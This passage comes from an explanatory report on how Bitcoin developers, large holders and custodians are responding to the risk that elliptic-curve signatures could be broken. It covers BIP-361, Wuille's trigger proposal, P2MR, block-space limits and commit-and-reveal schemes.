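Drake's October post did not change any published Bitcoin proposal or schedule. Adam Back and Rob Hamilton dismissed it, and Coinbase called for a transition strategy six days later but presented it as a response to quantum computers. On 24 October, *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026) still described BIP-360 as a draft.

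The developers did not change their schedule until 3 December. The announcement's nine signatories, among them Wuille and Antoine Poinsot, cited "recent events", including the discoveries that the American government had mentioned the day before. They said they knew of no concrete attack and had no private information. Roberts attributes the announcement to Bitcoin Core, but they signed as individuals and left adoption to Bitcoin's users. The danger resembles the one Drake warned of, since AI companies had made those discoveries, but the developers acted in response to the government's statement rather than his forecast.

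Large holders have mostly offered money and urged caution. In July crypto and finance companies launched the Bitcoin Security Consortium, according to PYMNTS's *Block and Coinbase Join Fight to Promote Bitcoin Security* (2026), and Strategy led a $15 million pledge for research. CoinLab's *BlackRock, Coinbase, Fidelity back Bitcoin post-quantum plan* (2026) reports that the consortium's nine members will fund, review and test the January drafts. At $300,000 a year each, $15 million would pay ten engineers for five years. That is a lot for a project with few full-time cryptographers, but very little compared with the $23 billion paper loss on Strategy's own bitcoin reported in Shubnell's *Saylor says Bitcoin remains secure against quantum threats* (2026). More testing could shorten the review, but it can't settle the argument about frozen coins.

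In early December, Saylor backed away from his suggestion about unmoved coins. Prior quotes him as supporting the development of post-quantum options while endorsing "no BIP, soft fork, hard fork, or coin freeze". He would accept a compulsory change only after independent experts had reproduced a forged signature. Strategy would lose heavily from either a panic or a theft, so his reassurance is weak evidence that the danger is small. Waiting for his standard of proof could also leave too little time to respond, because thieves may be able to forge signatures once experts can, and the soft fork would still be months or years away.

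### If the break is sudden

BIP-361 would offer little protection against a classical break in the next few years. Its phases assume that holders will have five years to move their coins. A thief with a secret method could empty exposed addresses throughout Phase A, when the old signatures would still work. The rescue protocol would still work, because seed proofs depend on hash functions, and developers could activate it early if they had finished it.

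In June, Wuille proposed replacing the fixed date with a trigger. *Giving teeth to expected EC disabling* (Wuille, 2026) describes new output types whose owners agree in advance that their elliptic-curve keys will stop working. One trigger is a tripwire, which Bitcoin Optech's *Newsletter #412 Recap* (2026) describes as a payment from a point on the curve whose private key nobody should know. Like the public test that could trigger Qureshi's recovery mode, it would reveal a classical break as well as a quantum one. The other trigger is agreement by a majority of miners. Boris Nagaev objected that miners might mistake a large ordinary theft for a quantum attack and lock the keys unnecessarily.

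A secret classical attack could instead go unnoticed, because miners might mistake it for ordinary theft and the thief would leave the tripwire alone. Output types such as P2TRv2 reveal the public key and rely on a timely trigger, so they protect much better against a quantum computer that people can see coming than against a secret attack.

P2MR would protect holders better once Bitcoin had a hash-based signature. A holder could put a Schnorr key in one script and a hash-based key in the other. If Schnorr signatures were broken, she would spend with the hash-based script, revealing only that script and a hash of the other one. The Schnorr key would stay hidden, so a thief couldn't attack it, and nobody would have to declare an emergency to protect her coins. This works only if she has never used the Schnorr script at that address and never shared the key in an xpub. It also requires both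 the new address type and the new signature to be active, which even at SegWit's pace would take until September 2028. Until then, P2MR protects against Drake's scenario no better than an existing hashed address does.

Block space would limit how fast holders could move their coins in a late rush. Spending a coin from a common type of hashed address takes about 272 weight units, so a block has room for some 14,700 such spends. If holders had 100 million separate coins to move, they would fill every block for 47 days, even with no other payments. Fees would rise sharply, and people with small balances would wait longest. Large custodians can avoid the rush by moving early.

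A break before 2028 would leave holders at fresh addresses with coins they couldn't safely spend. Beast and colleagues mention a method called commit and reveal, which needs no new signature scheme. The owner first records a hash of the public key and the intended payment. After many more blocks have been added to the chain, she reveals the key and makes the payment. Nodes accept it only if it matches the record. A thief who sees the key can then forge a signature, but he can't produce a record from before the key appeared. Bitcoin could add such a rule by soft fork, though each payment would take two steps and coins with exposed keys would get no protection. In July conduition told Bitcoin Optech that he hoped to start working on commit and reveal soon.

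The custody company Fireblocks announced another method on 2 December for custodians who don't want to wait for a soft fork. The method can prepare quantum-resistant transactions under Bitcoin's existing rules, according to *What Bitcoin's New Quantum-Resistant Transactions Mean for Holders* (Daodu, 2026).
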